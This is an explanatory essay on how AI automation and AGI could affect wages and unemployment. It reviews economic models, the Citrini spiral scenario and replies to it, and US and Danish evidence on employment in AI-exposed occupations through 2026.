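Some AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this literature means AI that can do every task people can. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what AGI would do to pay. They rank the tiny tasks that make up human work by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, as computers improve, machines can do tasks further up the ranking, and people crowd into the remaining tasks.

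While there are enough tasks that only people can do, workers are scarce and automation raises their wages. Past a certain point, there are too many workers for those tasks, and some have to do work that machines can also do. Everyone's pay then drops to the cost of using a machine for the same work. This can happen well before AI can do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, but once machines do about 83%, wages fall by about 85%.

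Investment pushes the other way. More machines, buildings and computers make each remaining worker more valuable, so the outcome is a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising; the economy grows about 2% a year |
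| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The last scenario is the closest to what people fear for office work, because Korinek and Suh have in mind AI that quickly automates cognitive jobs and is then held back by harder tasks, or by law and custom. Nine years is a long time for the people affected, even if wages eventually recover.

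The simulations illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Workers in the model accept whatever wage the market offers, so a fall in labour demand lowers pay but never causes unemployment. They also change tasks instantly and at no cost, which real office workers can't do.

In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and wages eventually fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. In one simulation they peak after about ten years. In another extension, governments or customers reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. If they reserve enough, wages can keep growing after AI could do everything. Reserving these jobs reduces output, slightly at first and eventually by almost everything the economy could have produced.

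### What would cap wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what an economy with AGI would look like in the long run. He divides work into work the economy needs more and more of to grow, such as producing energy or doing science, and work it can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. Restrepo calls the first kind "bottleneck" work, whether or not AI can do it. That word has a different meaning above, so I will call this kind essential work.

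Restrepo shows that with AGI and enough computing power, AI eventually does every kind of essential work, though people may do some of it alongside the machines. Some non-essential work is left entirely to people. Everyone can still find useful work, but they can't be paid more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If a computer can do an hour of a tax adviser's work for $8, no employer will pay a person more than $8 for it. This limit also applies to non-essential work, because employers would automate it if people charged more.

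Labour's share of income shrinks because the ceiling on wages stays fixed while the economy grows. Once AI does the essential work, output rises in proportion to computing power. Workers go on earning roughly the same amounts, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of the computers. This would take a while, judging by Restrepo's figures. The world's computers can do about 10^21 operations a second, and estimates for a human brain run from 10^15 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 8,000 times the computing power of today's computers. Computing power would have to double about 13 times to match all those brains on the lowest estimate, and about 23 times on the highest.

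Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this helps people working now. Restrepo compares future pay with pay in an economy without any automation by computers, but today's workers already benefit from a good deal of it. The AI-free zone would also have to outbid the AI economy for land, energy and materials, and Restrepo concedes that the argument fails in that case. It also covers only total pay, so it is compatible with large losses for particular occupations. Restrepo discloses in the paper that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, though the paper's conclusion about labour's share of income is not flattering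 to AI companies.

### Would people still want human work?

The ceiling on wages disappears if customers insist that a person do the work. Thompson and colleagues use the example of sport, where spectators pay to watch human effort, so a faster machine would not replace the athletes. Restrepo answers that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. Few parents would refuse a sick child the best available diagnosis because it came from a machine. His argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for sport.

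How much this matters depends on what people would spend their money on. Suppose they always spent a tenth of their income on things they would accept only from other people. Labour's share of income could then never fall below a tenth, and total pay would grow with the economy. Korinek and Suh's model starts with workers receiving about two-thirds of all income, so the economy would have to grow more than sixfold before a tenth of it matched what workers get now. At the 18% annual growth in their AGI scenarios, that would take about eleven years. But a few people can be enough to meet this kind of demand, as in sport, where millions of fans watch the same handful of athletes.

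New tasks are the other traditional source of hope, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's result that they always raise labour demand holds only if people do them. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI models is a new task, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, and reading and judging the result. AI that can do each of those can do the new job as soon as it exists. This argument is strong for AGI but weaker for current models, which still fail at enough things that new jobs can be built around what they can't do.

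Cost may delay all of this. Thompson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that AI was still far more expensive than people for many tasks. They cite a study of computer vision which found that human workers would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This argument has since become weaker for office work, because the estimated cost of a usable project on the Remote Labor Index has fallen so far.

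The effect on workers depends on what delays automation. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, employers adopt each new ability as soon as it works. Employment in the affected tasks then drops immediately, and pay can drop too.

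## What would turn job losses into mass unemployment?

In simple models of the labour market, such as Korinek and Suh's, automation can't cause unemployment because pay falls until employers want to hire everyone again. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses such a model, with a workforce of fixed size and a wage that always balances supply and demand, so "labor displacement" in the paper means only that machines take over tasks.

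Real economies have unemployment because pay falls slowly and people need time to find work they can do. How much unemployment AI causes therefore depends heavily on how fast employers' needs change.

### Why pay and workers adjust slowly

Suppose AI cuts the value of an analyst's work from $40 an hour to $30. Her employer would keep her at $30, but employers rarely cut salaries because workers resent it. Aaron Terrazas, a former chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Quartz that companies have quieter ways to cut pay, such as worse health insurance, smaller bonuses or more work for the same money. They can also freeze salaries while prices rise. At the current US inflation rate of 3.7%, a frozen salary takes about eight years to lose a quarter of its buying power. If the analyst's work loses a quarter of its value in one year, she will probably lose her job.

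People with unemployment benefits, savings or a partner's income can turn down badly paid work for a while. Minimum wages rule out some jobs altogether. If a computer can do an hour of a tax adviser's work for $8, as in the earlier example, no employer will pay an adviser more than that for it, and many US states set a higher minimum. For now, minimum wages matter little to professionals, who earn far more.

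Workers also can't move freely between jobs. An insurance analyst can't fill a nursing vacancy in another state without retraining, getting a licence and moving. She can take a shop job, but many people search for months before accepting such a large pay cut.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) adds job search to a simulated economy. AI "applicants" compete with people for openings but spend no time looking, so they displace workers even when they cost the same. Unemployment hardly changes if customers buy much more when prices fall, but otherwise it rises by 7.2 percentage points, which would take the US rate above 11%. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases, so the amount of automation alone doesn't determine unemployment. The simulation probably exaggerates AI's advantage in hiring, since real employers have to install and supervise the software.

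*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) takes a cruder approach, counting a chosen fraction of displaced workers as unemployed, starting with the least skilled, and assuming that the rest accept lower pay. Nobody has measured that fraction for AI, so the simulation can't show whether mass unemployment is likely.

### How many people lose jobs, and how many find them

The separation rate, s, is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month. The job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find work each month. Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, use a common comparison with a bathtub, in which separations are the tap and job finding is the drain. The water level settles when the two flows are equal, or sE = fU, where E is the number of employed people and U the number of unemployed. The unemployment rate is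 then:

u = s / (s + f)

The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) puts f at about 25%. With s at 1.04%, the formula gives 4.0%, the current US rate. The measured value of s is a little lower, at 0.9%. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures show that 1.4 million of 162.7 million employed people became unemployed between August and September 2026. The higher value makes up for people the formula leaves out, who start looking for work from outside the labour force, such as new graduates.

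| Change | Separation rate per month | Job-finding rate per month | Unemployment rate | Average time out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.04% | 25% | 4% | 4 months |
| More layoffs | 2.8% | 25% | 10% | 4 months |
| Less hiring | 1.04% | 9.4% | 10% | 11 months |
| Some of both | 1.56% | 14% | 10% | 7 months |
| Far more layoffs | 6.25% | 25% | 20% | 4 months |
| Almost no hiring | 1.04% | 4.2% | 20% | 24 months |

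If hiring doesn't change, separations would have to rise 2.7 times to produce 10% unemployment and six times to produce 20%. At 10% unemployment, more than four million people would lose their jobs every month, compared with the formula's estimate of about 1.7 million today. Layoffs on that scale would be hard to sustain for long.

A fall in hiring can do the same damage without any increase in layoffs. Employers stop replacing people who leave, and people already out of work stay unemployed longer. The average spell without a job rises from four months to eleven at 10% unemployment, which uses up savings and makes people less attractive to employers. The Richmond Fed has found little sign of better prospects for the very long-term unemployed.

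### What happened in 2009 and 2020

Unemployment rose in the 2007–09 recession mostly because hiring slumped. According to the San Francisco Fed, the job-finding rate fell by 45% between December 2006 and December 2009, while unemployment rose from 4.4% to 9.9%. By the formula, that drop alone would have raised unemployment to 7.7%, and separations would have had to rise by about 30% to account for the rest. The same two changes today would raise unemployment from 4% to about 9%.

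Shimer (2012), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, attributes three-quarters of the movement in US unemployment since 1948 to changes in how quickly unemployed people find jobs. *Job Loss, Job Finding and Unemployment in the US Economy* goes further and concludes that unemployment rises in recessions almost entirely because jobs become harder to find. These estimates may understate the role of layoffs, because layoffs add competitors for the same vacancies, which makes jobs harder to find.

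US employers cut 20.5 million jobs in April 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but most of the people who lost work were on temporary layoff. Unemployment fell quickly because they still had employers to go back to. By contrast, an employer that has replaced workers with AI has no reason to recall them.

The United States already has a mild version of the hiring slump. The job-finding rate fell from 30% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) attributes almost 80% of the rise in unemployment over that period to the lower job-finding rate.

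The San Francisco Fed found that the decline was concentrated among people who normally find work easily. The job-finding rate of unemployed college graduates fell by 30%, while the rate for people who hadn't finished high school rose. In 2006–09 the rate fell at every level of education. AI is one possible explanation, along with cuts at technology companies and government contractors. Because few graduates are unemployed, even a large fall barely changes the headline figures. If their unemployment rate started at 2%, a 30% drop in job finding would raise it only to 2.8%.

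A hiring slump also raises unemployment slowly. If the job-finding rate dropped to 9.4% tomorrow, unemployment would be about 7% after six months and a little over 8% after a year, on its way to 10%. If separations instead rose to 2.7 times their current rate, unemployment would be above 9% after six months. A low unemployment rate is therefore weaker evidence against a hiring slump than against mass layoffs.

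### Why speed matters so much

For unemployment to reach 10%, the low end of Dario Amodei's forecast, about ten million more people would have to be out of work than now. Whether ten million job losses would raise unemployment that much depends on how quickly they happen and how long people take to find other jobs.

| Ten million jobs disappear over | Displaced workers find jobs in 4 months on average | Displaced workers find jobs in 12 months on average |
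|---|---|---|
| Five years | 4.4% unemployment | 5.2% unemployment |
| One year | 5.9% unemployment | 7.8% unemployment |

None of these cases reaches 10%. Losing ten million jobs would cause mass unemployment only if almost nobody found other work or if the losses spread to other jobs. These estimates assume that the rest of the economy keeps hiring as usual, but it might not if the people who lost their jobs spend less.

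### When laid-off workers stop spending

The best-known account of how job losses could spread is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026). Citrini, which writes for investors, presents it as an imaginary memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

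In Citrini's scenario, AI improves and companies lay off office workers. Those workers spend less, so companies that sell to them earn less and buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini imagines a firm that cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall, so a weak economy doesn't stop it from buying more AI.

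Citrini expects white-collar job losses to hit spending especially hard because the top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. It estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3–4%. The drop would be delayed because well-paid people can live on savings for two or three quarters. Displaced professionals would also take lower-paid jobs and push down wages there, as in Citrini's example of a product manager who goes from earning $180,000 to driving for Uber for $45,000. Later, people with good credit records would struggle to pay their mortgages, which would hurt lenders.

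According to Quartz, the Dow fell 1.7% on the Monday after Citrini published the piece, and IBM's shares fell almost 13%. Investors apparently took the idea seriously, but their reaction isn't evidence that it's right. The scenario's timing is still possible, because its headline unemployment rate doesn't jump until 2027. But to get from 4.0% in November 2026 to 10.2% in June 2028, the number of unemployed Americans would have to grow by about 560,000 a month.

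The spending loop fades unless something else sustains it. Suppose a million professionals lose jobs paying $100,000 and cut their spending by half of what they lost, or $50 billion. If 60% of that money would have become other people's wages, another 600,000 jobs paying $50,000 each disappear. Those workers cut back too, which eliminates 180,000 more jobs, and so on. The additional losses total about 860,000 jobs, nearly doubling the original loss. For the loop to keep growing, each dollar of lost pay would have to eliminate more than a dollar of other people's pay. Citrini's spiral therefore depends on AI continuing to improve and employers continuing to cut jobs.

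### The case against the spiral

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied to the memo two days later, pointing out that the money saved on wages doesn't disappear, because companies can cut prices, invest the savings or pay them to shareholders. If the economy's output rises, total spending on it must rise too, as a matter of accounting. Citadel concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, few new investments and unlimited computing power.

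The accounting point is correct and counts against Citrini's "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. But it applies only to total spending, which can stay the same while employment falls, as when a company moves $10 million from salaries to data centres. Citadel lists the conditions needed for demand to collapse, but unemployment could reach 10% under much milder ones. By mid-2027 output is also falling in Citrini's scenario, so the scenario no longer conflicts with the accounting rule.

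Employers might keep cutting jobs until they ruin their own customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why, using a model in which several identical companies sell to the same customers, including each other's workers.

Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30, so a company saves $70 by replacing the worker. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and people spend half their income on the industry's products. Each replacement then costs the industry $35 in sales. With ten companies, the one that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of this, and its rivals lose the rest. It therefore keeps automating until fitting AI into the next task costs $66.50. If the ten companies decided together, they would stop when that cost reached $35. Each company automates almost twice as much as would be best for all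 of them, even though they can all see what is happening.

If AI saved only $20 per worker, each replacement would cost the industry $35 in sales, so automating would make the companies poorer as a group. But as long as there are at least two companies, each still gains by automating, whatever the others do. A promise to hold back wouldn't work, because every company would profit from breaking it. Falling wages reduce the problem, but remove it only if they drop almost to the cost of AI.

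The paper makes a convincing case that competition can push companies to automate too much, but it gives weaker support for a spiral of unemployment. In the basic version of its model, companies always produce and sell the same amount, so lost spending lowers prices and profits but never causes a second round of layoffs. That version also assumes that company owners spend nothing on the industry's products. In a version where owners do buy them, their spending reduces the problem but usually doesn't solve it.

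Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument also depends on lost spending not reappearing elsewhere. Normally, if owners save more, interest rates fall and other people borrow and spend the money. They accept that this would solve the problem in a smoothly working economy. They think it could fail if interest rates were already near zero, or if displaced workers had lost income permanently and couldn't borrow. They describe their result as a weakness in the economy's structure and don't claim that it is causing a crisis now.

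### What could slow the losses

Reorganising a company around AI is expensive, and this may do the most to slow automation. In the layoff-trap model, each additional task is harder to automate than the last, and doubling that difficulty halves the amount of automation. Citadel makes a similar argument, noting that companies adopted earlier technologies slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A slow start gives people time to retire or retrain, but it doesn't prevent a fast middle phase, when unemployment would rise.

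Computing power is another limit. If many employers tried to replace staff at once, they would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026), also from Citadel Securities, argues that the computing a task needs rises with the square of its complexity, which would protect the most complicated work longest. This limit will weaken as companies build more data centres and models become more efficient.

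Central banks usually fight unemployment by cutting interest rates, but the US Federal Reserve isn't in a good position to do so. Scheid (2026) reported in July that the Fed was putting inflation first and might raise rates, and inflation is still 3.7%. Citrini argues that cuts wouldn't help anyway, because they can't make a $180,000 product manager worth hiring when an AI agent does the work for $200 a month. That is probably true of the manager's old job, but lower rates could still create jobs in other businesses, such as construction, and limit the second round of losses.

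Governments can act more directly by paying benefits to people who lose their jobs, which keeps them spending. But unemployment raises the cost of benefits while cutting the taxes that pay for them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes this problem for Britain, where job losses among junior analysts and drafters would shrink income-tax revenue just as more people needed help. In Citrini's scenario, US tax revenue falls 12% below official projections while politicians argue. Governments can borrow, as they did in the pandemic, but investors might be less willing to lend to cover a loss of income that looks permanent. Benefits also don't change employers' incentives to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, of the policies they compare, only a tax on automation fully corrects those incentives.

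An ageing workforce helps limit unemployment because employers can shrink as people retire and fewer young workers need jobs. But the blog Conversable Economist (2026) suggests that older workers are less likely to quit, which leaves fewer vacancies for everyone else. Retirements therefore reduce layoffs but don't necessarily help someone who has already lost a job.

### Leaving the labour force instead

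Many people who lose their jobs would eventually stop looking for work, and they would no longer count towards the unemployment rate. This already happens on a large scale. According to BLS, of the 7.0 million Americans unemployed in August 2026, 1.9 million had found work by September and 1.4 million had left the labour force, at least for a while.

The simple formula leaves out those exits, as well as the millions of people who move directly between work and inactivity each month. With both included, using the BLS data, unemployment would settle at about 4.1% if all the September rates continued, with 61% of adults in work. If the job-finding rate of unemployed people then fell to 9.4%, unemployment would rise to only 6.8%, compared with 10% under the simple formula, but the share of adults in work would fall to about 56%.

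That is nearly the same loss of employment as in a 10% slump, though much of it would not show up in the unemployment figures. The calculation is conservative because it assumes that employers keep hiring people from outside the labour force at the current rate. The San Francisco Fed found that this rate has already fallen from 4.9% to 4.2% a month since early 2023, and by 20% for people aged 16 to 24.

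Older professionals with savings are the most likely to leave the workforce permanently. A 60-year-old accountant may retire early, while a 35-year-old with a mortgage has to keep looking or take worse-paid work. An AI shock that fell mostly on older staff could remove millions of jobs without producing 10% unemployment, because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. A shock that fell on younger workers would raise the unemployment rate more.

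## Has AI reduced white-collar employment overall?

White-collar employment in the United States has grown more slowly than other employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one count it has fallen. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused, because the gap is small and has several other possible causes.

Most of them compare occupations with high and low AI exposure. The result depends partly on which occupations they put in each group.

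### How researchers decide which jobs are exposed

Most researchers start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 occupations, but they score those tasks in different ways. Two of the measures are older than ChatGPT. In 2020 the economist Michael Webb compared the wording of job tasks with that of AI patents. In 2021 Edward Felten and colleagues rated how much progress in AI overlapped with the human abilities each occupation needs.

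Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues produced the measure that economists now use most. They asked people and the GPT-4 model whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. If E1 is the share of tasks that a model could speed up alone, and E2 is the share that would also need extra software, the score is:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

An occupation with ten tasks, three of the first kind and four of the second, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

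Another approach is to look at what people already use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to O*NET tasks. In early 2025, more than a third of those conversations involved tasks from computing and mathematical jobs, which employ 3.4% of US workers. The index misses jobs that AI could do soon, and it covers only one company's customers.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, compared the Eloundou and Anthropic measures of AI exposure. They took the most exposed occupations on each measure, covering about a fifth of private employment. Only half of the workers in one group were also in the other. If the measures were unrelated, the overlap would have been about a fifth, so they have something in common, but not much.

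Putting the wrong jobs in the exposed group makes real effects look smaller. If AI had cut jobs by 2% in truly exposed occupations, and half of the "exposed" group had been misclassified, the group as a whole would show a loss of only about 1%.

High exposure can also be a poor guide to job losses. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a well-known study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

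### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Between 2022 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of US occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to a brief from SIEPR, a Stanford institute. The brief uses the government's monthly household survey and Felten's measure of exposure, and it updates work by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. EIG (2025) tried five exposure measures to make sure its results didn't depend on any one of them. Anthropic's own study, which measures exposure by actual use of AI, also found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

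This is less reassuring than it looks, because the same rise in percentage points is a larger proportional increase for exposed workers, who EIG found are better paid, more educated and less often unemployed than others. If the unemployment rate had started at 2% in the most exposed fifth and 5% in the least exposed, it would have risen by almost 40% in the first group and 17% in the second.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Cleveland Fed economist Kaymak (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the trend, finding that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do more of the work, above all for young people. People in those occupations aren't losing their jobs faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones.

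Both findings could be right. SIEPR compares only the most and least exposed occupations, and the least exposed, such as construction and food service, may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Kaymak's result also fits better with other research on hiring. The Richmond Fed sorted workers into four groups by exposure and found that the rates at which they left unemployment moved closely together until 2023. Since then, the rate has fallen most for the most exposed group.

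*Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) examines the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment each month, whether for a job or to stop looking. Between July 2023 and March 2026, this share fell most for people from AI-exposed occupations who are otherwise almost always employed. But few unemployed people belong to that group, so it accounts for at most about a third of the overall decline. People from less exposed occupations account for roughly half.

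The Chicago Fed attributed almost 80% of the rise in US unemployment over a similar period to slower job finding. Together, the two estimates imply that steadily employed workers from exposed occupations explain at most about a quarter of the rise. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is driving the gap between these workers and everyone else. Their method doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they use Webb's measure, which draws on patents from before 2020 and could reflect other problems in the same occupations. Still, the only similar gap they found opened in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading.

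### Employment in exposed occupations

The largest set of records comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI by Eloundou's measure. That fifth would have had about 2% more jobs in June 2026 if it had grown at the average rate.

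Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses from AI, except among workers aged 22 to 25. But their sample isn't typical of the country. It leaves out firms that closed, so its employment grows faster than the national total, and it has too many large firms and workers in occupations exposed to AI. Job titles are also missing for about 30% of the workers, though the researchers could fill in some of them from other months.

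The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, have published a gloomier count. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the two groups found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They put white-collar employment at 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Their definition of white-collar work is clearly much narrower than the one behind the 90 million jobs counted earlier.

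The shortfall of 1.5 million probably overstates the problem. The US labour force now grows much more slowly than it did before the pandemic, so few kinds of work could have kept growing at their old rate. Slower labour force growth can't explain why white-collar jobs fell while other jobs increased, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might, and the two groups mention both as possible causes. Professional and business services, one of the main white-collar sectors, has also been adding jobs again since autumn 2025.

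The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, studies the mix of occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, occupations exposed to AI should make up a shrinking share of employment. The lab's first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and its researchers, writing for the think tank Brookings, described the labour market as broadly stable. The latest update, from 14 October 2026, again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

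This test is good at detecting a collapse but not a slow decline. If employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 2% and nothing else changed, that group's share of total employment would drop from 20% to 19.7%. Over three or four years, a change that small would be hard to distinguish from other changes in the mix of jobs.

Employers could also be paying exposed workers less while keeping them on. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use Claude most. This is weak evidence that AI is holding down office pay, because the drop was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, and top earners showed no significant effect. Low-wage workers had unusually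 large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises would produce the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting through hiring rather than base pay.

### Programmers

Programmers are the best place to look for an early effect because they use AI more than almost anyone else. Crane and Soto's broad definition of programmers, which includes software developers, web developers and some technical jobs, covers about 5.8 million people, or 3.7% of US employment. Their numbers grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards.

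Some of the slowdown might have come from the industries that employ programmers slowing down for other reasons. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many programmers there would be if each industry had grown or shrunk as it did but kept the same share of programmers on its staff. Actual employment fell behind that estimate by a little over 3% a year. Over three years, that comes to about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than estimated (5.8 million × 0.97³ ≈ 5.3 million). The occupations least exposed to AI mostly showed no such change.

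Crane and Soto don't claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of those people would have found work in other occupations. There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect. When they made the group of programmers about 25% larger or smaller, roughly half the results lost statistical significance. A 2022 change in US tax law made research spending, including developers' salaries, more expensive. And a statistical test placed the slowdown in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR cites two other papers that found hiring in exposed occupations falling before ChatGPT but after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates.

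However, the gap between actual and expected employment didn't widen much until mid-2024. By then, AI coding tools were far better and interest rates had stopped rising, so AI is a more convincing explanation for the later part of the slowdown than for its beginning.

Crane and Soto also tested their method on bank tellers, whose work cash machines partly replaced. The number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980 while banking grew. If tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce, there would have been far more of them. People often cite the flat number as proof that automation didn't hurt tellers, but an occupation can lose a lot of work to machines without shrinking if its industry is expanding.

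### How many employers use AI

Exposure scores describe occupations, but AI can only affect jobs at employers that use it. Estimates of how many do vary enormously:

| Source | Who is counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses, each counted once | About 20% in mid-2026; 25% by December |
| Dallas Fed | Texas firms in its business survey | Two-thirds in May 2026 |
| Ramp | Its own clients, who pay for AI tools | Over 50% |
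| Household survey | Employed people who use generative AI at work | Over 40% |
| Gallup | US employees | 53% at least a few times a year; 16% daily |
| Atlanta Fed | Firms, weighted by number of employees | Over 80% |

The mid-2026 Census figure and the Ramp, household and Atlanta Fed numbers come from SIEPR's brief. Fortune reported the December Census figure, and Gallup's results cover the third quarter of 2026. The Texas figure comes from *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026), which also reports that only 40% of the firms had used AI two years earlier.

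Most of the spread comes from what each survey counts. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, only 10% of the firms use AI, but that firm employs 91% of the workers. Ramp's figure is high because many clients of its expense-management software are technology companies. The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025, from whether a business used AI to produce goods and services to whether it used AI at all.

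AI use at work has clearly grown rapidly. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) reviewed the surveys in early 2025 and found estimates of AI use among firms ranging from 5% to about 40%. Gallup's 16% may be the most informative number for effects on jobs, since AI is unlikely to have greatly reduced the work of people who use it a few times a year.

### Firms that use AI compared with firms that don't

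Few employers report any effect on employment so far. In the Census survey, about 5% of firms say AI has changed how many people they employ, and as many report gains as losses. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 80% of executives say their AI investments haven't yet changed their headcount or productivity. Employers should know, but the Census figure counts firms, not jobs, so a bank that cuts 2,000 jobs counts the same as a bakery that adds one. Managers may also not count a position they never advertised as a job lost to AI.

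Ramp found that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% in the following two years, and that the firms spending the most on AI per employee accounted for the growth. This doesn't show that AI created those jobs, because growing firms are more likely to buy new software. A firm already growing by 5% a year would be about 10% larger after two years without AI.

Firms that adopt AI may also grow at the expense of their rivals. If an accounting firm uses AI to cut its prices and wins clients from a competitor, it may hire while the competitor lays people off. Comparing the two firms would make AI appear to create jobs even if total employment in accounting had fallen.

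Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer to solving these problems in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of their jobs and pay. AI had changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2%. One likely reason is that the workers who used AI saved only about 3% of their working time. Even if employers had turned all of that into job cuts, they would have cut only about 3% of those workers.

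Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict employment law is unlikely to have hidden the effect. The study's main weakness is that its surveys ended before agents could do long pieces of office work, so it provides little evidence about the tools employers are buying now. SIEPR notes that researchers have found the same fall in hiring of young people in exposed jobs in Britain as in the United States.

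### How large a loss could these studies miss?

Among the most exposed fifth of US workers, about 33 million people, a 2% loss like the gap in the ADP data would be about 650,000 jobs. The table shows what would happen to unemployment if all those jobs disappeared within a year.

| What the displaced workers do | Rise in the national unemployment rate | Rise in the exposed fifth's rate |
|---|---|---|
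| Stay unemployed all year | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Find jobs in 12 months on average | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Find jobs in 4 months on average | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Stop looking for work | None | None |

Such a loss could therefore be undetectable in the national rate, where monthly changes of 0.2 points are often just noise. Comparing occupations works better, but the household survey reaches only about 10,000 people a month in each fifth of the workforce, so chance alone can move the gap between two groups by around half a point. SIEPR's gap of 0.08 points is far too small to show which group did worse.

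A slower loss would be even harder to see in the unemployment rate. If the 650,000 jobs had disappeared evenly between November 2022 and June 2026, about 15,000 people a month would have lost work. If they took an average of four months to find new jobs, about 60,000 would be unemployed at any time, which would add less than 0.05 percentage points to the national rate.

Payroll counts are better at detecting large losses. If employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs at the ADP firms had fallen 10% behind the average, it would have shrunk by about 5%. Instead, it grew by 4%. This rules out very large losses at those firms up to June 2026, but not a loss of a few percent. It also doesn't show whether AI caused the 2% gap between the most exposed jobs and the average, because interest rates and the end of the hiring boom hit many of the same occupations.

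### Losses that averages hide

The main objection to these studies is that AI could seriously harm some groups without changing the average. The best evidence on this comes from California, where the state government and the University of California track new claims for unemployment benefit. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) shows no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Those occupations' share of claims is also not significantly higher than before the pandemic.

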